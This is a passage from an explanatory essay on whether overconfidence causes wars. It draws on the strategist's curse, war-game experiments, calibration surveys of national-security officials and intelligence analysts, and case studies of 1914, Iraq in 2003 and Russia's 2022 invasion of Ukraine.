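Optimism that appears only after the final decision for war cannot have caused that decision, so the theory works only if leaders commit themselves mentally while peace is still possible. That often seems likely, since a cabinet may approve preparations weeks before fighting begins. But historians would have to date the commitment from something other than the rise in confidence, or the argument would be circular. They would also have to rely on private papers, because any leader who has decided on war has good reason to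 sound confident in public. Government officials also differ from people placing two-dollar bets, since they have staffs to remind them of the risks, but also careers tied to the choice.

### The strategist's curse

A staff without any such bias can still become too optimistic by choosing the plan that looks best. The political scientist Dan Altman described this problem in 2015 and called it the strategist's curse.

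Suppose planners draw up ten ways to attack, each with a true 50 percent chance of success. Their estimates of each plan's chance are as likely to be too high as too low, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of them fall between 40 and 60 percent. The government adopts the plan with the highest estimate. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, so the chosen plan will appear to have about a 65 percent chance of success, even though nobody exaggerated the army's strength or hid doubts.

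The inflation grows with the number of plans, so conscientious staffs that examine more options are in this respect more at risk. On average, the best-looking of three plans would appear to have a 58 percent chance, and the best-looking of twenty a 69 percent chance. In the earlier bargaining example, two sides could no longer settle once their combined error passed 20 points. If each side picked the best-looking of three such plans, their errors would total about 17 points on average, which would still allow a deal. With five plans each, the total would rise to about 23 points, too much for them to settle.

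The ten-plan example is close to the worst case because all the plans are equally good. James Smith and Robert Winkler had described the same effect in business decisions in 2006, calling it the "optimizer's curse". Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, redid a faulty simulation and confirmed that the disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. If one plan is much better than the rest, it will usually be chosen on merit, and its estimate will be roughly right.

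Shared errors weaken the curse too. If all ten estimates depend on the same guess about the enemy's morale, a wrong guess raises or lowers them all together and gives no plan an advantage. If such shared guesses account for three quarters of the variance in the planners' errors, the chosen plan will look about 8 points too good on average, instead of 15. Real war plans surely share many assumptions, so the 65 percent figure is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

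A perfectly rational government would not suffer from the curse. It would know that the highest estimate is probably too high and pull it back towards the average of the group, further if the estimates were rough. In the ten-plan example, it would lower the estimate to 50 percent. The curse comes from a statistical oversight that experts often make. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that used data to choose a policy and then estimated how much it would help. All but two used a method that is open to this error and can report gains of around 60 percent when the true effect is zero. The remedy has been in print for some time. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician recalls a 2007 article that set out a similar correction and that other researchers have cited three times.

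War planners have much poorer data than business researchers and can rarely test a plan before they use it. The same arithmetic applies when a ministry chooses among proposals for new weapons, and the people promoting those proposals have their own reasons to promise a lot.

Altman's account is a serious rival to the psychological ones, because many of the facts that suggest vanity would also appear if governments were choosing among noisy estimates. Historians could tell the accounts apart if they had a complete set of planning papers. Suppose a government considered ten plans. If the planners suffered from positive illusions, their estimates for all ten would be too high. Under Altman's strategist's curse, the estimates would be about right on average, and only the chosen plan would look too good. If Johnson and Tierney are right, the estimate for the chosen plan should rise further after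 the government has chosen it. Historians will seldom be able to make this comparison, because staffs rarely write down odds for plans they reject.

### Leaders and the people around them

The same problem arises when governments choose people rather than plans. A president who promotes the general with the most encouraging forecast is picking the highest of several uncertain estimates, and will on average get someone too hopeful. Confidence can also help a career directly. In experiments that Cameron Anderson and colleagues published in 2012, people who overrated their ability seemed more competent to others and gained higher standing in their groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest that overconfidence helps politicians win elections, although their simulation did not include this.

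It is much less clear whether the effect extends to heads of government. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon argue that people who propose using force tend to win policy debates because common biases make leaders receptive to them. American Heritage's *Optimism in War* cites George McClellan, a Union general in the American Civil War who was repeatedly pessimistic, as a counterexample. McClellan reached the top, but Lincoln removed him, so his case offers some support to each side.

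If governments strongly favoured confident people, their officials should be more overconfident than the public. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman found officials about as overconfident as students and financial professionals. This is evidence against strong selection for confidence among officials, though a few dozen presidents and prime ministers could still be unusually overconfident.

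Experience and the choice of advisers may matter more than temperament. In *Are You Certain?*, Schub draws on declassified documents about Cold War crises involving the United States. He argues that overprecision, or unjustified certainty, is most likely when a leader has never been in combat or when the officials who run diplomacy take no part in estimating the enemy's strength. He thinks certainty about an opponent favours peace only when the evidence justifies it.

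An autocrat's subordinates may also be afraid to bring bad news. Suppose many officers judge a war plan independently, with the same errors as before, and the true chance of success is 50 percent. If those who think the odds are worse than even keep quiet, the ruler will hear an average estimate of about 58 percent, though no officer has lied. A shrewd ruler will suspect this and adjust the reports downward. But the ruler cannot tell how many officers have stayed silent, and officers who expect the adjustment have a reason to exaggerate.

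Armies in freer countries also filter what they report. In *Self-Deception and the 'Conspiracy of Optimism'*, Vandepeer (2019) recalls Vincent Eyre, one of the few survivors of the British army that perished in Afghanistan in 1842, whose account of the campaign is still a warning against undue optimism. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list "conquest is easy" among the false beliefs that militaries sometimes spread, with the European armies of 1914 and the European air forces of the 1930s as examples. The notes add that scholars disagree about how far soldiers are to blame. The same list includes exaggerated accounts of other countries' hostility, which give a government more reason to fight a preventive war without making it more confident of winning.

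Group discussion may not correct such mistakes. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested three biases that push people towards conflict in three large experiments. People tend to mark down a proposal because a rival made it, to assume that harm was intended, and to gamble when the alternative is a certain loss. Groups showed these biases about as strongly as individuals did, whether they had a leader or decided as equals. Joshua Kertzer applied the result to Ukraine in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022). He said that Vladimir Putin might take greater military risks after an invasion that went worse than expected, and that group deliberation would probably not reduce that willingness.

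None of the three biases is overconfidence, so Kertzer and colleagues provide only indirect evidence about it. Two of the biases make a settlement harder to reach, because people think worse of an offer if it comes from the enemy, and a leader who would rather gamble than accept a loss doesn't meet one of the conditions of Fearon's argument.

How much a group reduces overconfidence depends on where the error comes from. If ten advisers independently assess each of Altman's ten plans and average their results, the typical error falls from 10 points to about 3, and the best-looking plan appears to have a 55 percent chance instead of 65. But if all ten advisers overrate their own army by 8 points, their average will also be 8 points too high, and the government may trust it more because they agree.

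## What experiments and surveys have measured

Researchers can rarely check a government's estimate of its chances in a war, so they have looked for overconfidence in games, questionnaires and intelligence files that record forecasts as numbers. Their results conflict, partly because they measured different forms of overconfidence in people doing different tasks.

### A war game for 200 volunteers

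*Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), by Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether overconfident people start wars. About 200 volunteers each led a fictitious country in a computer game, in a dispute with another country over diamonds. They could negotiate or go to war.

Before playing, each volunteer predicted their final rank among all 200 players. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100th place, but players typically expected to finish well inside the top half. Those who later attacked without provocation had predicted better ranks for themselves than those who did not. Players who predicted better ranks also tended to finish lower, so their optimism did not reflect skill.

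Men attacked more often than women and were more optimistic. *Dead Certain*, a later paper by Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012), summarises the result as overconfidence among the men but not the women. The experimenters also measured testosterone in the players' saliva. Players with more of it expected to do better, but this link disappeared within each sex. The experiment does not show that testosterone makes people overconfident, because men have far more of it than women and another difference between the sexes could have produced the overall pattern.

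The players stated their expectations before the game began, so their attacks could not have caused their confidence. But the researchers did not assign confidence at random, so a competitive temperament could have caused both the high predictions and the attacks.

The volunteers who played this computer game also faced different pressures from a head of government. Nobody dies in a game, and a player has no cabinet, voters or general staff to answer to. Johnson and colleagues later acknowledged that the players may have been trying to win rather than choosing what they thought was the best policy. We also can't put the players' predictions into the bargaining formula, because they predicted their rank among 200 people, while the formula needs the probability of beating one particular rival. The game does show that people who overrate themselves may be more willing to attack, at least when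 they risk little by doing so.

The 2012 experiment used more realistic crises. Its 130 participants, all men and mostly students, played a US president facing three separate crises: a hijacked airliner, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan and a possible coup against a socialist leader in Latin America. In each, they chose whether to make concessions, negotiate or use force, then rated their choice's chance of success from 0 to 10. They used force about a third of the time. More confident men tended to choose more aggressive policies, but the correlation was weak (0.19, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). General optimism about life was not significantly correlated with aggression.

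This experiment measured confidence rather than overconfidence, since nobody can know how an invented crisis would have ended. The men also rated an option they had already chosen, so choosing it may have raised their confidence, as placing a bet seems to have done at the Vancouver racetrack. Alternatively, they may sensibly have wanted better odds before using force, because a failed attack does more damage than a failed negotiation.

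Johnson and colleagues reject this last explanation, partly because Republicans were more confident than Democrats in almost every comparison of people who had chosen the same policy. None of these differences was statistically significant on its own. Even if they are real, they show that confidence varies with politics, and people could still want better odds before they attack.

### When most people can expect to beat the average

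The high predictions in the war game may have been rational, even though 200 people cannot all finish in the top half. *Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011) argues that rational people can also produce the above-average self-ratings that Taylor and Brown, in their 1988 article on positive illusions, had called mistaken on similar grounds.

The working paper *Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) gives an example in which a third of drivers have low skill, a third medium and a third high. Their chances of causing an accident in a given period are 4/5, 2/5 and zero, respectively. Drivers don't know their own skill at first, but after one period each knows whether they have caused an accident. The table shows what they should then believe about their skill.

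| Skill | Chance of an accident | Share of all drivers | Share of drivers without an accident | Share of drivers with an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4/5 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/3 |
| Medium | 2/5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| High | 0 | 1/3 | 5/9 | 0 |

A driver who has had no accident has a 5/9 chance of being in the top third, and should expect to be better than average. Since 60 percent of drivers have had no accident, a survey would find that 60 percent rate themselves above average, even though all of them have reasoned correctly. The other 40 percent rate themselves low enough that the whole population's beliefs average out to the truth.

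Fey and Ramsay's example of the unproven weapon works the same way, since two thirds of its countries could rationally expect to beat a random opponent. An army that has done well in recent exercises may be in a similar position to a driver who has never had an accident.

This does not justify every high self-rating. *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013) gives a simple test. Suppose a fraction x of a group each believe they have at least a probability q of being in the top y. If they are right, at least a fraction qx of the group should turn out to be in the top y. Only a fraction y can be, so if qx is larger than y, some of them must be mistaken.

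In a 1981 survey, 82.5 percent of American drivers placed themselves in the top 30 percent for skill. If each thought this at least 50 percent likely, and their estimates were accurate on average, at least 41 percent of drivers would be in the top 30 percent, which is impossible. In the same survey, 77 percent of Swedish drivers thought they were safer than the median driver. By the same reasoning, about 39 percent of drivers would have to be in the top half, which is possible, so this result does not show overconfidence.

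Even the American result depends on what the drivers meant by their answers. Benoît and Dubra describe someone who is unsure of her reaction time and has to say which decile of the population she belongs to. She could reasonably choose the sixth, seventh or eighth decile from the bottom, depending on whether she reports her mean, median or most likely estimate.

To avoid this ambiguity, Benoît and colleagues had people bet. In one of their two experiments, volunteers chose whether to try to win $10 by scoring in the top 30 percent on a quiz or by drawing a blue chip from a bag in which half the chips were blue. Anyone who prefers the quiz should think they have at least an even chance of reaching the top 30 percent. If more than 60 percent of people prefer it, some of them must be overestimating their chances.

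Both experiments found genuine overplacement, though not on every test. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015) describe this as evidence that withstands the 2011 objection. Of four other teams that used sound tests, two also found overplacement and two, including Moore and Healy, did not. The quizzes in both experiments were deliberately easy, so the results give little reason to expect overplacement on a task as hard as a war.

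The objection applies more to the war game players' high predictions than to the poor results of the most hopeful players. If the players reported their average expected rank, rational predictions would have centred on 100th place, so theirs were too high. If they reported their most likely rank, high predictions are only weak evidence of overconfidence. The poor results are harder to reconcile with rational prediction, because people who make good use of what they know about themselves should tend to do better when they expect to.

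### Nearly two thousand officials

Researchers can avoid the problem of rankings by asking people for probabilities and comparing their answers with the facts. The largest study of this kind on officials is Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO members and partners who were studying at four military education programmes in Canada, Europe and the United States. Nearly three quarters were serving in the military. In most classes more than 90 percent took part, so the sample was not limited to people who like answering such questions.

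Officials each estimated the chance that a statement was true for 30 to 40 statements, and made 63,130 estimates in total. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A small share were predictions, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

A calibration curve shows how well probability estimates match the truth. If an officer gives each of ten statements a 90 percent chance of being true and six are true, the curve has a point at 90 percent on the horizontal axis and 60 percent on the vertical axis. The officer's other estimates add points in the same way. A perfectly calibrated officer's points would all lie on the diagonal, where the two figures are equal.

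When Friedman's officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only 57 percent of the time. Statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, by answering 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Some officials answered in words instead of numbers, and 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

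Friedman compares the officials with 775 people on an online platform, who took the same survey as one of the classes, and with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament.

| Group | True when they said 80 percent | True when they said 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 55% | 62% |
| People on the online platform | 55% | 55% |
| Good Judgment Project forecasters | 75% | 85% |

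The tournament's forecasters answered different questions, so their better results may not reflect better judgment. The comparison with the online group is fairer and suggests that a career in national security does little to reduce overconfidence.

A Brier score measures the accuracy of a set of probability estimates. It is the average squared difference between each estimate and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. In the example of the officer, the six true statements each add 0.01 and the four false ones each add 0.81, for an average of 0.33. If the officer had said 60 percent every time, the score would have been 0.24. Anyone who answers 50 percent to everything, admitting complete ignorance, scores 0.25.

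The officials' average score was 0.28, and 68 percent of them would have done better by answering 50 percent throughout. They were generally good at telling which statements were more likely to be true, but they lost more by being too certain than they gained from what they knew. Friedman calculates that 96 percent of them would have improved their scores by being less certain about every statement.

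The choice of questions may explain part of this, because a survey full of hard questions, or of facts that surprise most people, will make anyone look overconfident. Friedman used more than 250 questions and found much the same pattern in almost any subset of them, so a few trick questions are an unlikely explanation. But the 33-point gap at 90 percent comes from these officials' answers to this survey, and they might do better on questions they deal with at work.

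The officials also answered quickly, without consulting colleagues or files. Friedman therefore presents the results as a measure of intuition, which is only one part of a decision. He argues that first impressions still matter because people adjust them too little, and because crises often leave no time for careful analysis.

### A habit of saying yes

The officials were off by 33 points when they said 90 percent, but by only 22 points when they said 10 percent. They seemed more likely to believe a false statement than to reject a true one.

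To check whether the question wording had caused this, Friedman prepared opposite versions of 280 questions. For example, some officials estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100 percent, but they added up to 110 percent on average and exceeded 100 percent for 244 of the 280 questions. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with any statement they are given.

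Differences in experience, the benign explanation of better-than-average ratings, cannot explain why both of Friedman's groups leaned towards yes. Friedman assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have had much the same knowledge.

He links this habit to mutual optimism, since a government that is too hopeful about a war has also accepted a false statement. If two cabinets each ask their officials how likely their side is to win, and the answers are too high by the same 5 points, the two estimates will add up to 110 percent. In the earlier bargaining example, where each side would lose a tenth of the prize's value by fighting, this 10-point disagreement would halve the bargaining range but still leave room for a deal.

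This bias depends on how the question is framed, though. The same officials might overrate the enemy if their minister asked whether the enemy would win. The bias makes both sides optimistic only if each government starts from the idea of its own success, as it may well do when considering a plan of attack.

### From facts about the world to a war

Friedman's survey mainly measured overprecision, or excessive certainty in one's judgments, while mutual optimism requires each side to overrate its own chances. Almost none of the questions were about the prospects of the officials' own country in a war, though a few came fairly close, such as whether Iraqi forces would retake Ramadi or Mosul within six months. Applying the results to war therefore requires a further assumption about whether each side tends to overrate or underrate its chances.

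In the survey, officials who said 80 percent were right 55 percent of the time. Suppose two governments exaggerate to the same degree when their evidence gives side A a 55 percent chance of winning. A puts its chance at 80 percent, and B puts its own at 20 percent. Both are far too certain, but they agree on the odds. With the same costs as before, A will hold out for at least 0.7 of the prize and B will concede up to 0.9, so the range of possible deals is as wide as before. They avoid war, though A gets better terms than the evidence justifies.

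Now suppose that each government slightly favours itself and, without overprecision, would put its own chance of winning at 55 percent. Their estimates differ by only 10 points, and they can still settle. If overprecision raises both estimates to 80 percent, A demands at least 0.7 while B will concede no more than 0.3, and no deal is possible.

Overprecision can therefore turn a small disagreement into a dangerous one, but it does not explain why each country would favour its own side. That tendency needs another cause, such as the positive illusions that Taylor and Brown described, different secret information, or planners who consider only how their own country's attack might succeed. Friedman's data make it credible that overprecision exaggerates disagreements, but evidence that each side favours itself has to come from other research.

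The officials were even more overconfident in their predictions than in their judgments about facts. This matters because governments have to predict whether they would win a war. However, the predictions may have been harder than the factual questions, which could explain the difference.

### Analysts who were not sure enough

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) came to nearly the opposite conclusion after examining 1,514 real intelligence forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts had attached probabilities to their forecasts, such as a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Experts from outside the analysts' division later determined what had happened.

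The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, far better than the 0.28 in Friedman's survey. Mandel and Barnes divide this score into three parts:

score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the overall frequency of the events as the probability, which here was 0.240. Discrimination, which measures how well the analysts separated events that happened from those that did not, lowered the score by 0.182. Calibration error, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies, raised it by only 0.016. For the officer who said 90 percent ten times and was right six times, uncertainty is 0.24, discrimination is zero because all the estimates are the same, and calibration error is 0.09, which gives the 0.33 calculated earlier.

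The Canadian analysts' calibration error came mostly from too little confidence. On average, their estimates were about 8 percentage points too close to fifty-fifty. Mandel and Barnes found that they could improve the forecasts by replacing 75 percent with 90 percent, and 90 percent with certainty. The analysts were more underconfident about harder questions and about those that mattered more to policy, whereas people in experiments usually become more overconfident as questions get harder.

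The researchers left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, mostly those with ambiguous outcomes, which could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were. When the researchers scored these forecasts as partly right or unknown, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up on 3,622 forecasts, again found underconfidence in the 2,013 that the researchers could convert into numbers. It found no evidence that the analysts did well because their topics were easy.

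In the magazine Policy Options, the researchers remark that it is hard to be overconfident when you are usually right. Someone who picks the right side in 94 percent of cases can be at most 6 points too confident on average. The officials in Friedman's study were right much less often, so they could be overconfident by a much larger margin.

The Canadian analysts also worked under very different conditions from Friedman's officials. They wrote about regions they knew well, consulted colleagues, and had to defend each forecast to a manager. Mandel and Barnes think having to answer to sceptical readers made the analysts cautious. The analysts could probably also leave out questions on which they had nothing useful to say, while Friedman's officials had to answer every survey question. But working conditions may not be the whole explanation, because *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National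 Security Intelligence* cites experiments in which intelligence analysts were also underconfident.

American intelligence has a more mixed record. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation from National Intelligence Estimates, the US government's most authoritative assessments. The judgments were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. He also cites Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner's study of 99 forecasts on various subjects, which found overconfidence in some areas, underconfidence in others and poor calibration overall.

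Stastny and Lehner's *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) assessed forecasts written in words, so other analysts read the reports and estimated the probabilities that the wording implied. A critique, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, points out that these estimates closely tracked the readers' own beliefs about each question. Some of the reports' apparent poor calibration may therefore come from the readers.

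Together, these studies fit the view that people are often far too certain when they answer alone and from memory, and that review by colleagues and managers can remove this overconfidence or even turn it into underconfidence. They are hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone who works in national security is overconfident. However, the studies were not designed to compare answers given alone with reviewed ones, and their participants also differed in many other ways.

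The Canadian result applies to decisions for war only to the extent that leaders work like those analysts, and sometimes they clearly do not. Friedman notes that senior members of George W. Bush's administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq in 2003, and relied on the intuition that American forces could easily stabilise the country. The Canadian analysts were also forecasting events abroad for a government that wanted neutral advice, and did not have to estimate whether their own army would win.

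## What past wars show about leaders' expectations

Researchers have to use the records of particular crises to work out what a cabinet believes when it decides on war, because games and surveys cannot show this. The best-known attempt is Johnson's *Overconfidence and War*. Two of its four main cases, 1914 and Vietnam, became wars. The other two ended peacefully, at least for a time. In the Munich crisis of September 1938, Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia, and in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its nuclear missiles from Cuba.

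According to *US fights not for freedom* (Palaima, 2005), Johnson looked for four things in each case: leaders who overrated their own side, leaders who underrated the enemy, neglect of intelligence, and estimates of victory that added up to more than 100 percent. *Who dares wins* (2004), Johnson's doctoral thesis on the same cases, concludes that leaders kept their positive illusions in check at Munich and over Cuba, but that in 1914 and Vietnam these illusions led them to fight "against unreasonable odds". In a clear case of neglected intelligence during the Vietnam War, Walt Rostow, an adviser who favoured bombing North Vietnam, suppressed an official report that argued strongly that bombing would not work, and it never reached President Lyndon Johnson.

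Dominic Johnson thinks that whether illusions lead to war depends mainly on the type of government and how openly it debates. The type of government cannot explain the American cases, since the United States was a democracy both when it avoided war over Cuba and when it escalated in Vietnam. Eighteen months before the missile crisis, President Kennedy had approved the Bay of Pigs landing, a failed attempt by Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. Schub (2016), in *Certainty and War*, finds that Kennedy sidelined his diplomats and relied on the CIA, which was very sure about the prospects of a popular uprising in Cuba. The openness of debate fits these three decisions better than the type of government does.

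But the cases differ in other ways. A war over Cuba could have become nuclear, and overconfidence about victory cannot rule out a deal when both sides expect losses on that scale. Kennedy and Khrushchev might therefore have settled even if both had overrated their forces. At Munich, the British government feared German bombers more than the German air force of 1938 justified, so the peace may have depended on Britain overestimating German air power. Four cases are too few to separate these influences. Knowing how a crisis ended also makes it hard to judge fairly whether a cabinet neglected its intelligence.

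A much larger study supports Johnson's view of debate but not of the type of government. The political scientist Tyler Jost classified how 152 countries organised advice on national security between 1946 and 2015. Mastro (2025) reviews his book in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*. In "integrated" systems, defence, diplomatic and intelligence officials talk to one another and check each other's advice. In "siloed" systems they report separately to the leader, and in "fragmented" systems they are left out of the decision. Leaders with integrated systems achieved their goals in crises more often, and the kind of system predicted results better than whether the country was a democracy. Elected leaders sometimes bypass formal advice. President Lyndon Johnson made many of his Vietnam decisions at informal Tuesday lunches instead of in the National Security Council,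 and India's Jawaharlal Nehru marginalised his defence advisers before the 1962 war with China.

Jost measured whether leaders got what they wanted, which is only indirect evidence of what they had expected. Good advice might help a leader by supplying facts, without correcting any bias. Leaders also choose their own advisory systems and tend to keep out officials who could harm them politically, so leaders with the worst advice may be in difficulty for other reasons too. Mastro adds that leaders can receive accurate intelligence and dismiss it because it conflicts with their beliefs.

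### What Europe expected in 1914

The military historian William Fuller describes the traditional view of 1914, that nearly everybody expected a decisive war that would end within months, if not weeks. In the 1970s, the historian Lancelot Farrar popularised the name "short-war illusion" for this belief. If the belief was that common, Europe's leaders badly underestimated the losses that fighting would bring.

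David Morgan-Owen's survey of newer research, *Imagined War* (1914-1918-online, 2025), finds no consensus on any side that the war would be short. German military leaders had recognised for three decades that a long war was possible, perhaps likely. They planned rapid campaigns because they expected their enemies' larger populations and economies to give them the advantage in a long one. *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (1914-1918-online, 2021) likewise says that the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's scheme for avoiding a war on two fronts, arose because planners recognised that Germany had to prevent a war of attrition. Moltke decided against invading the Netherlands partly so that it could remain a neutral "wind pipe" for supplies to Germany if the war dragged on. In late July 1914 he warned the German chancellor that the coming war would ruin civilisation in most of Europe for decades.

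The other armies had similar doubts. Joseph Joffre, the French commander, did not count on one decisive battle and wanted his opening attacks to tie down German troops while Russia advanced in the east. In Britain, Lord Kitchener said the war would last at least three years, and ministers agreed with little argument to raise new armies that could not be ready until well into 1915. The phrase "over by Christmas", which people now quote as proof of the illusion of a short war, came into use partly as a reproach to men who had not yet enlisted.

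Lieber (2007) argues in *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, and did so "with eyes wide open", knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody.

This evidence counts heavily against the idea that leaders expected an easy war. It counts less against overconfidence about winning, because a general can expect a long war and still overrate the chance of victory. British observers hoped that the Russian army, the "steam-roller," would deal Germany the decisive blow. Some in France and Russia expected British economic and naval pressure to finish the war within four months. Each ally was relying on another to do what it could not. German planners knew what would happen if the quick campaign failed but had no good plan for that case. This resembles the pattern Jervis described, in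 which leaders believe in a military solution because they can't bear the alternatives.

Gloomy remarks are not always reliable evidence of what a leader expected. Tierney (2024), Johnson's co-author on the Rubicon theory, finds that leaders tend to deny any control over events when a bad outcome is close, partly to avoid responsibility and protect their self-image. A minister who called the war inevitable in July 1914 may have believed it, or may have wanted to avoid blame. Even if he believed it, he could still have expected to win.

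The main rival explanations for the war of 1914 do not require overconfidence. Moltke wanted to fight before Russia grew stronger, and Fey and Ramsay show that a war can begin even when both sides are pessimistic about winning it. Another explanation is private information. For much of July, German policy rested on the mistaken assumption that a war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia could stay local, but Russia had no easy way to prove that it would fight. The clearest errors of 1914 therefore concerned who would join the war and what allies would contribute. The belief in a short war is the best-known error, but it had the least support among the people who planned the war.

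### Victory and its aftermath in Iraq

Before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, its government correctly expected to defeat the Iraqi army quickly. American-led forces took Baghdad in about three weeks. But the government misjudged what would follow. According to Schub's article *Informing the Leader*, President Bush watched the people of Basra react to the arriving troops and reportedly asked, "why aren't they cheering?" The White House budget director had suggested the war would cost $50 to $60 billion, but by 2014 Congress had provided about $800 billion for operations in Iraq.

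Correctly forecasting the battle did little to make the decision sound. In the bargaining formula, a government's minimum demand depends on how much of the prize it expects to have after the war, which depends only partly on winning battles. Suppose side A has a 95 percent chance of defeating the enemy's army, and its losses from fighting would equal 0.1 of the prize's value. If victory would give it 90 percent of its political aims, it should reject any settlement worth less than about 0.76. If victory would give it only 40 percent, it should accept anything above 0.28. A government that expects 90 percent when it would get 40 will therefore wrongly reject settlements between 0.28 and 0.76, nearly half the possible range, even if its forecast of the battle is right.

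Private information is a poor explanation for why the Bush administration misjudged the aftermath of the Iraq War. Saddam Hussein's secrecy about his weapons made it harder to judge the threat he posed, but the doubts about post-war Iraq came from inside the American government. Schub finds that Bush relied on the Pentagon, which was very sure that Iraq would be stable after Saddam, and sidelined advisers who expressed more uncertainty. Because those advisers raised their doubts before the war began, criticism of the administration's judgment does not depend on hindsight.

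Fear of Iraq's future weapons explains why some officials wanted to fight, but not why they expected a stable country afterwards. The Bush administration had made little systematic effort to study what would happen if Iraq became unstable, which a government that saw the war as a gamble would have prepared for. This weakens the defense that the war was a reasonable gamble that failed. Iraq is the strongest of these cases for overconfidence, particularly overprecision, because the sidelined advisers differed from the Pentagon mostly in how sure they were.

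### Russia's plan for Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its forces tried to seize Kyiv but failed and withdrew. According to analysts who later reconstructed the plan from captured documents, Russia had allowed about ten days for the main campaign. Johnson writes in a commentary for RSIS that Russia misjudged strategy, logistics, manpower and Ukraine's will to resist, as well as sanctions and foreign help for Ukraine.

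Many Western observers also expected a quick Russian victory. American officials reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours, and intelligence chiefs later admitted they had underrated Ukraine's will to fight. These observers had no reason to flatter the Russian army, so Russian vanity cannot explain the whole error. As in Russia's war against Japan in 1904, outsiders lacked the same facts as Russia's leaders and made much the same mistake.

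The Western error was narrower, though. Officials in Washington who thought Kyiv would fall misjudged the battle, but they were also discussing how to support a Ukrainian insurgency afterwards and preparing the sanctions that Moscow underestimated. The Kremlin seems to have misjudged the politics and the cost of the war as well as the battle.

| Decision for war | The fighting | The political result | The cost |
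|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Planned a quick win but knew it might fail | Expected to gain, and lost | Expected it to be high |
| United States, 2003 | Broadly right | Far too hopeful | Far too low |
| Russia, 2022 | Far too hopeful | Far too hopeful | Far too low |

Nobody outside the Kremlin knows exactly what Vladimir Putin expected when he invaded Ukraine. According to press accounts, Russian intelligence officers told him that Ukraine's government would collapse. Until Russia opens its files, historians cannot say whether he believed bad reports, discouraged good ones or ignored them all. The best evidence is the invasion plan, which sent columns deep into a country of some 40 million people with so few troops and supplies that it made sense only if its planners expected little resistance.

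Russia's invasion of Ukraine also has explanations other than overconfidence. Ukraine and its supporters had private information about how hard they would fight, some of which would have been difficult to demonstrate. Fear that Ukraine would move closer to NATO could explain why Putin attacked when he did. But neither that fear nor indifference to casualties explains why the plan was so weak, because a ruler who doesn't care about his soldiers still wants to win. The need for surprise may explain some of the weakness, since Russia could not prepare its troops for a long war without revealing that it planned one. A Hoover Institution commentary on the 2026 war with Iran attributes Putin's confidence to two decades of smaller successes. If so, he drew too broad a lesson from real victories.

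### Leaders who gain while others pay

A leader can start a war that is bad for the country without misjudging anything. In *Wars, Rulers, Rationality*, the sociologist Michael Mann argues that most wars have been irrational in their means or ends, and that rulers and the people around them were almost always responsible. Some of those wars may still have served the rulers' own interests.

In the earlier bargaining example, two equally strong countries would each lose 0.1 by fighting. If each leader feels only a fifth of that loss, the range of possible settlements shrinks from 20 points to 4, and it disappears if each overestimates their chances of winning by just over 2 points. If each leader would also gain 0.03 from the war itself, through popularity or a firmer hold on power, each prefers fighting to an even split, and no settlement satisfies both even if neither overestimates their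 chances.

Overconfidence and the pursuit of personal gain often contribute to the same war, but they leave different evidence. Either kind of leader should sound optimistic about the war in public. In private, an overconfident leader should still be optimistic, while one who fights for personal gain should be more sober.

By this standard, Germany in 1914 looks more like a case of leaders risking war for private gain than Iraq does. Morgan-Owen cites the historian Stig Förster, who argues that German officers were prepared to risk war partly because their high social position depended on their claim that they could win one. Their private doubts fit that account well. But they might also have believed that Germany needed the war, and people seldom write down such selfish motives. In the case of Iraq, optimism appeared in the government's own advice as well as in its speeches.

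### Hindsight and missing cases

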